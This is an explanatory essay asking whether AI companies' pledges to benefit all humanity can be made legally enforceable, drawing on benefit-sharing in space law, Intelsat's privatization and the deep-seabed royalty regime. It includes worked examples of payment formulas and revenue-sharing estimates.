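# Can commitments to benefit all humanity from advanced AI be made enforceable?

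## What the promises say and what enforcing them would require

Benefit-sharing means giving part of the money, products, data or skills gained from a resource to people who did not exploit it. States began writing it into treaties in the 1960s, first for outer space, then the deep seabed, then plants, microbes and other genetic material. AI companies now make promises in much the same language. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three of them. Google DeepMind wants to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI goes furthest and declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own.

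The companies that made these promises have different legal forms. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, later added a business with capped investor profits, and then turned that business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is a PBC with a special trust attached. Lévesque concludes that all of them settle conflicts in favor of financial interest. The wording of their promises does little to show whether anyone could sue them for doing so.

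A good moral argument does not by itself make a commitment enforceable. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technologies as consequential as advanced AI. They draw on human rights, the good that sharing would do, the luck of where people are born, the common stock of knowledge that inventors build on, and the injustice of the world economy. Even if all these arguments succeed, they leave open whom a farmer in a poor country has a claim against, and for how much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that human rights duties traditionally fall on states and that it is not obvious why technologists should fulfil them. They also accept that people may disagree about the size of each share, and they offer no detailed plan for delivering the benefits.

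### Four promises compared

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose formal title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, contains the oldest of the clauses below. The relevant articles of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea are in *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, where "the Area" means the seabed beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. The Convention on Biological Diversity sets out its general aim for genetic resources in *Article 1. Objectives* and the working terms in *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources*. The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles on the company's website.

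| Text | Words of the promise | Who should benefit | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, Art. I | "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries"; "the province of all mankind" | All countries | States active in space, with no specified task |
| United Nations, law of the sea, Arts. 136, 137, 140 | "the common heritage of mankind"; "equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits" | Mankind as a whole | The International Seabed Authority |
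| Convention on Biological Diversity, Arts. 1, 15 | "fair and equitable sharing of the benefits"; "upon mutually agreed terms" | The country that provided the material | Each member state, through its own laws and policies |
| OpenAI, Charter | "benefits all of humanity"; "used for the benefit of all" | All of humanity | OpenAI |

The phrases "province of all mankind" and "common heritage of mankind" have very different legal meanings. The space treaty uses the first and attaches no payment to it. Common heritage is a legal status under which no state may own the resource and those in charge of it must share the benefits. Because mankind cannot sign contracts or collect payments itself, Article 137 of the seabed rules vests the rights in mankind and appoints the International Seabed Authority to act on its behalf. Article 140 requires activities to benefit mankind only "as specifically provided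 for in this Part", so the duty extends no further than the detailed rules.

The biodiversity convention starts from nearly the opposite premise. States have sovereign rights over their genetic resources, and a foreign user needs the government's prior informed consent. The benefits go back to the providing country on terms the two sides agree, and none are owed to humanity as a whole. This promise is narrower, but it has an identifiable creditor who holds something the user wants. Lawyers and negotiators would call this an access condition, a rule that lets the creditor withhold something the debtor needs until the debtor accepts the duty to share.

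OpenAI's Charter is as broad as the space treaty. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI commits to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all. The Charter does not specify a sum of money, list recipients or set out a procedure for complaints.

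### The chain behind an enforceable promise

A promised benefit is enforceable only if nine things are in place: a debtor, a trigger, a payment formula, a collector, a recipient, a claimant with standing, a forum, a remedy, and limits on exit.

Suppose a company called Northlight signs an agreement with a fund. In any financial year in which its audited AI revenue exceeds $50 billion, Northlight will pay the fund 2 percent of the excess by the following June. The fund will divide the money equally among the health ministries of 60 named low-income countries. If Northlight has $80 billion in audited AI revenue one year, it owes the fund 2 percent of $30 billion, or $600 million, and each ministry should receive $10 million.

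The debtor is the state or company that owes the benefit. If the agreement had read "the gains from AI shall be shared", no one would owe the $600 million. The same problem can arise less visibly when the company that signs is a shell and the revenue goes to a subsidiary that did not sign.

The trigger is the event that makes a payment due. Audited revenue is a decent trigger because an outsider can check it. "When AI has transformed the economy" is a bad one, and it becomes useless if Northlight's board decides when that has happened. The payment formula then turns sales, profits or output into an amount. If the agreement said "a fair share" instead of "2 percent", the parties could argue for a decade, and a judge might not pick the number for them. The base matters as much as the rate. If the agreement referred to profit, Northlight would owe nothing with $80 billion in revenue and $81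 billion in costs.

A collector must also inspect the accounts, send the bill and take in the money. Without one, the ministries depend on Northlight's own report of what it owes. The recipient needs to be equally specific. If "humanity" replaced the list of 60 ministries, the fund would hold $600 million with no rule for paying it out.

Suppose Northlight does not pay. To sue, a claimant needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court or tribunal. Having lost out is not enough. The ministries did not sign the agreement, so they have to show that they are third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders to a contract who are entitled to enforce a promise in it. That often depends on what the signatories intended, which is a reason to state the entitlement in the agreement. If only the fund can sue, and Northlight appoints the fund's directors, the fund will probably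 not bring the claim.

The forum is the court or tribunal that can hear the case, and the remedy is what it can order. Within one country, the legal system usually provides both, since ordinary courts hear contract claims and can seize assets to satisfy a judgment. Between states, neither is automatic, because an international court generally needs the consent of the state being sued. If a tribunal can only declare Northlight in breach, the ministries cannot get an order from it for Northlight to perform or pay compensation.

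Exit is any way a debtor escapes the duty: withdrawing, never joining, moving to another legal regime, or restructuring. Northlight's board might cancel the agreement in December, before the year's accounts close, or sell the AI business to a sister company. A stronger agreement would bind successors, require long notice and preserve debts that have already arisen. Real texts are often looser. Article XVI of the space treaty lets a state leave one year after giving written notice. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) leaves OpenAI even more freedom, promising only to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

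If there is no collector, recipients can hire their own accountants, and if the promise states no sum, a court will sometimes estimate a reasonable one. It is much harder to make someone a debtor when they never agreed to anything.

### How law binds states and companies

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent, and the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. For example, the International Seabed Authority has more than 170 members, but the United States is not a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which established it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*, 2026). The convention's payment rules therefore do not bind the United States as treaty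 obligations.

Companies do not join treaties, so the usual solution is to make states answer for them. Article VI of the space treaty gives states international responsibility for private space activities and requires them to authorize and supervise private operators. Article 139 of the law of the sea convention has a similar rule, but a state is not liable for damage caused by a sponsored company's breach if the state has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures." Making the company itself pay requires a national law or a contract with the company.

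A company can also bind itself through a contract, its founding documents or a charitable trust. How enforceable a promise is depends heavily on which document contains it. OpenAI's Charter, despite its name, is not a corporate charter in the legal sense, but the nonprofit's Articles of Incorporation contain almost the same sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, explains that the sentence in the Articles defines a charitable purpose. The nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to advance that purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce that duty.

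The attorney general traditionally represents the public in enforcing a charitable trust because, according to the Supreme Court of California, the beneficiaries are "ordinarily indefinite" and so cannot enforce it themselves. The beneficiaries of a charity for all humanity are about as indefinite as possible. In many jurisdictions only the attorney general can enforce the trust, according to *A Charitable Catch-22*, though California also allows certain private suits. A brief by the California Attorney General (2022) concerned whether a charity's director who sues over misconduct can continue the suit after leaving the board. If not, a board could end a lawsuit by removing the director who brought it. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that the director keeps standing.

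A PBC's directors must balance profit against its stated public benefit, but *Not for Private Gain* points out that they owe no duty that the public, or an official acting for it, can enforce. Shareholders can sue, but they have a financial reason to favor returns. The letter criticized a plan that OpenAI later revised. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions on the use of charitable assets, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, reported that the nonprofit remained in control.

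### Money, access, a say, and restraint from harm

"Benefit" can mean at least four things, and a party that promised it may deliver one and claim to have delivered them all. The seabed rules address the four separately. Article 140 covers money, Article 144 covers technology transfer, Article 145 covers protecting the marine environment from harm, and Article 148 covers the participation of developing states.

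In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish three kinds of material benefit a country might receive from AI: development resources such as computing power and training, access to finished AI systems, or a share of the financial proceeds. Money gives the recipient the most freedom to choose, but it may leave a country just as dependent on foreign technology as before. Computing power can reduce that dependence but raises security worries. Access to finished systems may be the easiest to arrange, partly because companies want customers anyway. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models, hundreds of millions of times in all, so some sharing may be redundant.

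A company could use that observation to argue that a cheap or free chatbot already benefits humanity and that it owes nothing more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would reject this as a general defense because their standard requires actual material benefit, not just the opportunity to benefit. The Charter does not settle the point. Altman's principles lean toward access, with easy-to-use AI and plenty of computing power for everyone. On money, he suggests that governments "may need to consider new economic models", which shifts responsibility from the company to them. He also wants democratic processes for key decisions about AI but does not specify a vote or a body to hold it.

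The appropriate remedy depends on the kind of benefit promised. A court can order a debtor to pay a fixed sum, but an order to supply technology must specify a quantity, a price and a standard of quality. A right to take part in decisions is of little use unless decisions made without the holder can be overturned. Restraint from harm is often the easiest to enforce, because ordinary law already provides a claimant and a forum. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over a cyberattack by AI agents, relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes and does not depend on the Charter. A victory would not send money or technology to people outside California who have never used OpenAI's products.

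### Unpaid, not yet due, or too vague to tell

A missing payment can have different explanations. If Northlight earns $80 billion and June passes without a payment, it has failed to deliver a benefit that was due, which is nonperformance. If Northlight earns $40 billion, the ministries also receive nothing, but nobody has broken a promise.

Deep-sea mining belongs with the $40 billion case. In July 2026 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin described commercial mining of the deep seabed as "an activity never undertaken before", with royalties and benefit-sharing still under negotiation. No miner has failed to pay a royalty on commercial production in the Area, because there has been no such production. It is fair to criticize states for taking decades over the rules, but the delay is a problem with the trigger and the formula, and treating it as default would lead to the wrong remedy.

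Other promises are too loose for anyone to say whether anything is due. A rough test is to imagine giving a neutral accountant the promise and every relevant fact about the debtor. The accountant could calculate a figure for Northlight, but not for Article I of the space treaty or a duty to benefit all of humanity. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* makes a similar complaint about the whole policy debate, in which both "sharing" and "benefits" remain nebulous and contested. Longer wording does not necessarily help. Fortune (2026) found in OpenAI's filings that in 2016 and 2017 the organization wanted AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". That is fuller than the present mission, but the accountant still could not determine how much "as possible" requires. A mission can also leave a subject out, and a scholar quoted by Fortune expected it to be hard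 to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when their missions do not explicitly mention it.

A vague promise can also look as if it is not yet due. In the Charter's only clause with something like a trigger, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. The suggested threshold is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI says only that a typical condition "might be" this, leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, and does not say who estimates the odds or decides which projects qualify. A rival laboratory that believed the threshold had been met would have no agreed way to show it.

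## Outer space: a shared-benefit duty without payment terms

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in October 1967, gives states a duty to use space for the benefit of all countries. In *Inclusive Space Law*, Deplano (2023) counted 113 states that had ratified the treaty, but found that states have largely overlooked this duty. The treaty set up no body to collect or distribute anything. Later attempts to fill this gap produced a treaty that the main space powers refused to join and a declaration that lets each state choose its own terms.

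### How much Article I requires

The negotiators never defined "benefit" or "interests". An earlier Soviet draft had referred to the whole of mankind, and the final text refers to all countries "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development". This wording doesn't specify what poorer states will get, though it sounds like a concession to them. According to Deplano, delegates' statements at the time suggest that they had scientific data and research findings in mind, which are very different from a share of revenue.

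Before the United States ratified the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recorded its understanding that the first paragraph of Article I left the country free to decide how to share the benefits and results of its space activities. The committee's view does not bind the other parties, but if it is right, each country can decide for itself how much to share.

Suppose a company licensed in one country mines ice on the Moon and sells it as rocket fuel for $500 million. Deplano describes three scholarly readings of what that country then owes. On the narrowest reading, the country has complied as long as the mining does not harm other states. A more generous reading requires the activity to benefit every state at once, however little each receives, so publishing the survey data might be enough. The most demanding reading requires a benefit that each state can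 actually use, so a country with no space industry might need training or equipment before it could use the data. None of the three readings specifies what percentage of the $500 million must be shared.

Some scholars go further and treat Article I as only a moral obligation. Töpfer (2026), in *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, a master's thesis from Vienna, argues that the article is binding but that states have never accepted compulsory technology transfer or a fixed share of anyone's profits. That leaves a duty to cooperate, to take other countries' interests into account and not to shut them out. This seems the best reading, since the article uses the word "shall" but nobody has paid in sixty years. The duty would matter if a state tried to close off part of the Moon, but it gives a government very little basis for claiming a share of the ice revenue.

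Deplano doubts whether that government could sue, even if every party to the treaty has a legal interest in compliance. On Deplano's account, only an injured state can enforce the duty, and without criteria for sharing, no one can tell which states the miner has injured. This view of standing may be too strict. In 2012 the International Court of Justice let Belgium bring a case against Senegal under the UN Convention against Torture without showing any special injury. But that convention, unlike the Outer Space Treaty, has a clause sending disputes to the court. A state that established both standing and jurisdiction would still have to say how much sharing the treaty required.

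Deplano proposes a proportionality test that states and companies would use to decide, case by case, how much sharing is appropriate. States would have to accept some such test before a court could confidently calculate a sum owed under Article I.

### The Moon Agreement postponed the hard part

The UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in December 1979. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, much as the law of the sea convention does for the deep seabed. It also commits the parties to set up an international regime for exploiting those resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".

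One purpose of that regime is "an equitable sharing by all States Parties" in the benefits. The parties must give special consideration to the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that contributed directly or indirectly to exploring the Moon. In the ice example, a poor member could claim a share because of its need, and the miner's home state could claim one because of its efforts. Article 11 does not specify how to weigh these claims.

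The agreement also does not identify who decides when the trigger has been met, that is, when mining is "about to become feasible", so a state that benefits from delay can always say the technology is not ready. Even if the trigger were met, the parties would only have to begin building the regime, and no payment would be due. Deplano, drawing on the space lawyer Bin Cheng, describes Article 11 as a compromise reached in intense informal talks after years of stalemate. The drafters declared common heritage at once and left the rules for a future treaty, which states have never negotiated.

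Critics objected almost exclusively to the common heritage principle and its apparent effect on property rights (Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland 2010). Companies feared that they would have no secure title to what they mined, or that an international body would control access, as in the seabed plans of the time. In the United States, the L5 Society, which promoted settlements in space, campaigned against ratification. The United States and the Soviet Union did not join, and China still has not. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland considered most of the criticism unjustified. They may be right about the law, since a future regime could protect miners' property, but investors would have to commit money before knowing its terms.

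Most developing countries also stayed out, although the agreement would share benefits only among its parties, so rich countries' self-interest does not fully explain the low membership. Developing countries apparently saw little value in the promise of an unspecified share in a future industry.

Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, in July 2022. In January 2023 it gave notice that it was leaving the Moon Agreement, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, reducing the number of parties from 18 to 17. It owed nothing when it left because the agreement's benefit-sharing regime did not exist. Deplano judges that none of the remaining parties is a major spacefaring state.

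### The 1996 declaration

Developing countries also tried to strengthen Article I directly. In 1986 a group of delegations asked the legal subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space to take up benefit-sharing. In Deplano's reconstruction, three demands emerged in those years: mandatory cooperation with developing countries, transfer of space technology and know-how, and an equitable share of the benefits.

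In December 1996, the General Assembly adopted a much weaker text, usually known as the Space Benefits Declaration. It repeats most of Article I and adds that cooperation should take particular account of developing countries' needs. But it leaves states free to determine all aspects of their cooperation "on an equitable and mutually acceptable basis". A rich state can therefore decline a proposal by saying the terms do not suit it. The declaration is also not legally binding.

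Some scholars nevertheless regard the declaration as an authoritative interpretation of Article I, because the Assembly adopted it without opposition. Deplano disagrees, because adoption by consensus means only that states did not insist on a vote, and some of them may not have intended to follow the text. The dispute hardly matters to a country seeking money, because even if the declaration does interpret Article I, it supports the states that want discretion.

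Useful cooperation has taken place since then. A 2013 agreement to build a satellite required a French company to train selected Brazilian engineers and transfer a limited amount of technology. Japan and Rwanda made a similar arrangement for small satellites in 2018, and the European Union has supported satellite-based air traffic services for 18 African countries. Töpfer treats UN training, data access and technical assistance as part of what Article I has come to mean, but the Brazilian engineers were trained because a satellite contract required it.

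### Who owns what a company extracts

Several governments gave space miners precise rights while the duty to share stayed vague. A 2015 US law entitles American citizens and companies to possess, own, transport, use and sell resources they lawfully recover from asteroids and elsewhere in space. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Pavlova and Klyuchnikova describe how these laws secure companies' ownership of extracted material, and report Russia's criticism of the laws, in *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities*.

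Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Supporters of laws that grant title to mined resources compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where crews own their catch even though no state owns the water. Opponents answer that a state cannot grant title to something it has no authority over. Deplano's reading of Article I favors the miners, at least on payment. Deplano argues that because space is open to everyone and belongs to no one, a spacefaring state owes the rest of the world no compensation for using it.

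The Artemis Accords take the same position on title. The United States and seven other countries launched them in 2020 as political commitments without the force of a treaty. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Latvia and Jordan signed in April 2026, bringing the total to 63 countries, according to a NASA announcement reposted in eldispensador's *Principles for a Safe, Peaceful, and Prosperous Future in Space* (2026). China and Russia have not signed and are planning their own lunar station, but Deplano finds that both programs foresee using lunar resources on a first-come, first-served basis while sharing scientific findings "as appropriate".

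A UN working group is drafting principles for space mining. Its mandate, set out on the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, mentions benefit-sharing only as a possible subject for later work. The group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, wrote the July 2025 text, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*. Steven Freeland had also defended the Moon Agreement in 2010. The main part of the draft repeats that space mining shall be for the benefit of all humankind.

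Freeland and Ahmed put the contested provisions in a separate part for issues on which the group had no common understanding. That part includes the Artemis signatories' position that extraction is not inherently appropriation. It lists possible rules for equitable sharing and for handing over a portion of the extracted resources only as items that states might develop when they revise the principles, so a government could accept the whole list without owing anything.

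Two more drafts followed in 2025. The sentence on extraction had still not been agreed in the October version, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). In April 2026 Freeland told delegates that they would receive a consolidated text by early September and that the group was aiming for consensus by 2027 (United Nations transcript, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*). The United States told the same session that the world needs no further legally binding space agreements (separate United Nations transcript). In *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025) expect that the principles could win broad support without resolving the main disagreements. Even with that support, the principles would only be recommendations.

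### Reserved places in orbit

Narrower promises have worked better in space law. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers above the equator, stays over the same point on the ground. Satellites that are too close together and use the same frequencies interfere with each other, so good positions are scarce. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use, normally gives priority to whichever government files first. By the 1970s, countries without satellites saw that the best positions might be taken before they could afford to launch anything.

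ITU conferences responded by reserving capacity in certain frequency bands. Under Appendix 30B of the ITU's Radio Regulations, which dates from a 1988 conference, every member state has an orbital position with a set amount of bandwidth and a service area covering its own territory. Separate plans do the same for satellite broadcasting. A state keeps its place without having to launch a satellite or prove a need, and later applicants must avoid interfering with it. Unlike Article I, these plans define both who benefits and how much they receive.

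But the reservation does not include a satellite or the money to build one, so many places have stayed unused. The plans have also not fully protected the reserved places. States can apply for additional systems, and some have done so for commercial operators whose coverage extends far beyond the state's borders. Under the broadcasting plans, a government that failed to answer a notice in time could lose protection because the rules treated its silence as consent. By 2019, interference from newer systems had made some reserved places hard to use, and an ITU conference that year created special procedures to help the affected countries obtain better ones.

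Paper claims have also been a problem outside the plans. In the late 1980s Tonga filed for 16 positions under the ordinary first-come rules, many more than it could use itself. After other operators objected, it ended up with six, and it leased positions to foreign companies. This let a small country make money from a scarce resource, but the money went to Tonga and its partners rather than to other countries without satellites.

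### The duty written into Intelsat's privatization

Intelsat began as an intergovernmental organization that provided satellite communications worldwide. In July 2001 its member states transferred its satellites, customer contracts and other operating assets to a new private company, also called Intelsat. They kept a small treaty body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to supervise the company. OpenAI's restructuring later raised the same basic problem of how to carry a public mission into a for-profit company.

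ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) sets out the terms of its public services agreement with Intelsat. The company must maintain global coverage and connectivity, serve its "lifeline" customers and give all users non-discriminatory access. Lifeline customers were mainly in poor or poorly connected countries that depended on Intelsat and might have lost out when it began to seek profit. The agreement provides for services on a commercial basis, so these customers still had to pay, but they benefited from continued supply on protected terms.

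The agreement describes these duties as the consideration for the assets, meaning what the company gave in return. The company also received the right to use valuable orbital positions and frequencies. ITSO calls these the members' "common heritage", though here the phrase refers to specific ITU registrations rather than to the legal status of the seabed. The United States and the United Kingdom hold the registrations and license them to the company. Access to the frequencies carries a fairly strong condition. According to an ITSO (2026) brochure, an amendment in force since January 2017 allows another operator to receive frequencies that the company gives up, misuses or loses, provided that the new operator also signs a public services agreement.

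Supervision has been the weak point. The company must send ITSO regular reports, and in 2006 it agreed that these would cover network plans, customers, revenue and quality of service. It later stopped providing all the information it had promised. ITSO also has limited power over the orbital positions. When the company wants a change that could affect global connectivity, ITSO has 30 days to raise concerns with the licensing government, which then decides.

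ITSO also depended on Intelsat for its budget. A fixed mechanism covered the first twelve years, after which ITSO's director general and Intelsat's chief executive had to negotiate the funding in good faith. They reached agreements covering 2013 to 2019. Intelsat then refused to pay, talks over funding for 2020 and 2021 failed, and ITSO began arbitration over the money and the missing data.

Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in the United States in May 2020, which suspended the arbitration. ITSO survived on a series of short-term settlements and fell into debt. The bankruptcy also created a risk that Intelsat could reject the agreement. US law lets a bankrupt company reject an executory contract, roughly one in which both sides still have substantial duties to perform, and the other side is usually left with a claim for damages. Intelsat emerged from bankruptcy in 2022 with the agreement still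 in place, but the risk remains. ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025) proposes a paper for the next meeting of its member states explaining why the agreement should never count as an executory contract.

The satellite operator SES completed its purchase of Intelsat on July 17, 2025. Ex Terra JSC's *SES Cleared for Acquisition of Intelsat* (2025) gives the price as $3.1 billion. ITSO reports that when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the sale, it confirmed that SES had taken over the public-service duties and the related license conditions. The British government had not given a similar confirmation by late October 2025. SES has been more cooperative than Intelsat was and has agreed to fund ITSO through fiscal year 2028.

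ITSO and the FCC hold that the duty still binds the company, but it is much less clear whether lifeline customers are getting what they should. ITSO could not determine whether Intelsat had fully met its obligations in 2025, because it had too little information. The separate lifeline contract is "no longer in force", according to the director general's October 2025 paper, which calls for new measures to ensure that the company keeps serving those customers. The paper also lists weaknesses in the main agreement, including funding, information sharing, dispute resolution and the lack of penalties. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones* (February 2026) discussed possible changes for its members to consider. SES, which already has the satellites, would have to agree to them.

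## Deep seabed mining: how payments would be calculated and shared

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went much further than the space treaties. Its 1982 text specified who would pay and what percentage, and it set up the International Seabed Authority to collect the money. Industrial countries refused to join on those terms, so in 1994 states removed the percentages and many other provisions. They are still negotiating what will replace the percentages.

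### The 1982 terms

The negotiators were mainly interested in polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Under Article 13 of Annex III to the convention, a company that wanted to mine them would pay $500,000 to apply for a contract and $1 million a year once it had one. When commercial production began, the company could choose between two payment systems.

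Under the simpler system, the company would have paid 5 percent of the market value of the processed metals for ten years and 12 percent after that. A mine producing $1 billion of metal a year would have owed $50 million a year at first and $120 million later. Under the other system, the company would have paid a lower charge, 2 percent and later 4 percent, plus a share of its profits from mining. That share rose with the company's return on investment, from 35 percent of the lowest portion of profit in the early period to 70 percent of the highest portion once the company had recovered its costs. A mine with low profits would have paid less under this system, but the Authority would have had to audit the company's costs, which companies have a reason to overstate.

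The Authority was also supposed to mine the seabed itself, through a body called the Enterprise. Each applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Applicants had to promise to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent equipment on the open market. A limit on seabed production protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

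### What the 1994 Agreement removed

President Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the Law of the Sea Convention. He objected to the compulsory transfer of private technology, the lack of assured access for qualified miners, and a voting system that gave the United States too little influence. He also objected that later amendments could bind the country without its consent. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, and most industrial countries stayed out for the next decade.

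The compromise was the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). Part XI is the convention's chapter on the Area, and the Agreement overrides it wherever the two conflict.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Percentages in the treaty; $1 million a year from the start of the contract | No percentages; annual fee only from commercial production, at a level the Council sets |
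| Technology | Duty to sell to the Enterprise | Purchase on the open market or through joint ventures; the Authority may ask companies to cooperate |
| The Enterprise | States finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must begin with joint ventures |
| Production | Ceiling on output | No ceiling |
| Later changes | A review conference could amend the system for every member | Ordinary amendment procedure |
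| Council votes | No group veto | A majority within one interest group can block a decision |

The common heritage principle and the reserved sites survived, as did the Enterprise, though in a much reduced form. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) recommended a total budget of $794,500 for the Enterprise for 2027 and 2028, which is far too little to build a mine.

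The 1994 Agreement made a less conspicuous change that gave wealthy states influence over how the Authority shares the money. It created a 15-member Finance Committee and reserved seats for the five largest contributors for as long as the Authority depends on members' dues. The committee decides substantive matters by consensus, and the Authority's other bodies must take its recommendations into account when they adopt sharing rules. Any large contributor can therefore hold up a proposal at an early stage.

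These concessions brought most industrial countries into the convention. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate never approved it. Developing countries had therefore given up the fixed rates and guaranteed finance, and the country that had objected most strongly still did not join.

### Setting the royalty

The 1994 Agreement replaced the old percentages with principles. ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Section 8. Financial Terms of Contracts* reproduces the most important ones: payments must be fair to both the contractor and the Authority, and rates must fall within the range for mining similar minerals on land. The second principle prevents the Authority from undercutting land-based mines, but it also prevents it from charging a premium on the grounds that the minerals belong to mankind.

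Negotiators have considered several designs. A flat royalty takes the same percentage of the minerals' value every year and is the easiest to check. A stepped royalty starts low so that the company can recover its investment. A price-linked royalty rises with metal prices. A royalty combined with a profit share follows the mine's actual success more closely but brings back the problem of auditing the company's costs. The payment system for nodules was still a priority for a Council working group in July 2022, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Briefing Note* (2022), and royalties remained under negotiation four years later.

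The trigger for royalties is clearer than the rate. An earlier draft of the mining regulations, posted by the German Environment Agency, would require a contractor to pay royalties from the date commercial production begins. An inspector could verify that date, but could not verify whether the Moon Agreement's trigger had been met.

A mine on land usually pays tax on its profits as well as royalties. A state that sponsors a seabed miner could exempt it from tax, giving it a lighter burden than its competitors on land. IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code* describes a proposed "equalization measure" that would bring the effective tax rates of seabed and land mining closer together despite such exemptions.

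Thiele, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The benefit sharing regime of the International Seabed Authority*, criticize the whole approach for using industry models that leave out environmental costs. They would allow mining only if it brought humanity a net benefit after counting damage to the ocean. This test seems closer to the idea of common heritage than matching the rates on land does, but the net benefit would be much harder to calculate because scientists know so little about deep-sea ecosystems.

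### Dividing the money between countries

The Finance Committee has been working on sharing rules since 2018. According to the International Seabed Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future*, the Authority studied three formulas for dividing royalties and built an online model that lets any member compare its share under each. The formula in Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund* uses the geometric mean of a country's share of population and the inverse of its income per head, with an adjustment for vulnerability.

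Without the vulnerability adjustment, each country's weight is the square root of the ratio of its population to its income per head. Suppose one country has 100 million people with an average income of $10,000, and another has 1 million people with an average income of $1,000. Their weights are 100 and about 32, so the large country gets 76 percent of the money and the small one gets 24 percent. A split by population alone would give the small country only 1 percent.

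*Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, by Bombaka and Tippet, estimates what countries might receive. Greenpeace, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, commissioned the work. The estimate assumes that six mines open by the early 2030s. It uses revenue figures from a model that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team built for the Authority, and a sharing arrangement from a 2025 report to the Finance Committee. In the long term, contractors would receive 94 percent of the revenue, or $12.1 billion a year in 2018 dollars.

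These assumptions allow a calculation for a single mine:

1. If $12.1 billion is 94 percent of revenue, the total is about $12.9 billion, or $2.14 billion for each of the six mines.
2. The remaining 6 percent gives the Authority a royalty of about $129 million from one mine.
3. The Authority's own costs come out first. The Finance Committee recommended a budget of $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028, or about $15 million a year, which leaves $113 million.
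4. An average African country would get 0.49 percent of that, or about $555,000 a year.

In the early years, contractors would pay a 2 percent royalty and keep the other 98 percent of revenue. Revenue would average about $925 million per mine, so the royalty would bring in $18.5 million from each. If only one mine were operating, most of this would go to the Authority's budget, and an average African country would receive about $15,000.

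Bombaka and Tippet's own figures cover all six mines:

| Average annual payment, 2018 dollars | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average African country | $344,000 | $1.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |
| Brazil | $2.3 million | $12.2 million | $23.6 million |

The first column already looks too early, since the mining rules are unfinished. The average African share is smaller than the roughly 0.58 percent each country would receive if 172 member states split the payments equally. A formula that favors poor countries can produce this result because it still gives a lot of weight to population.

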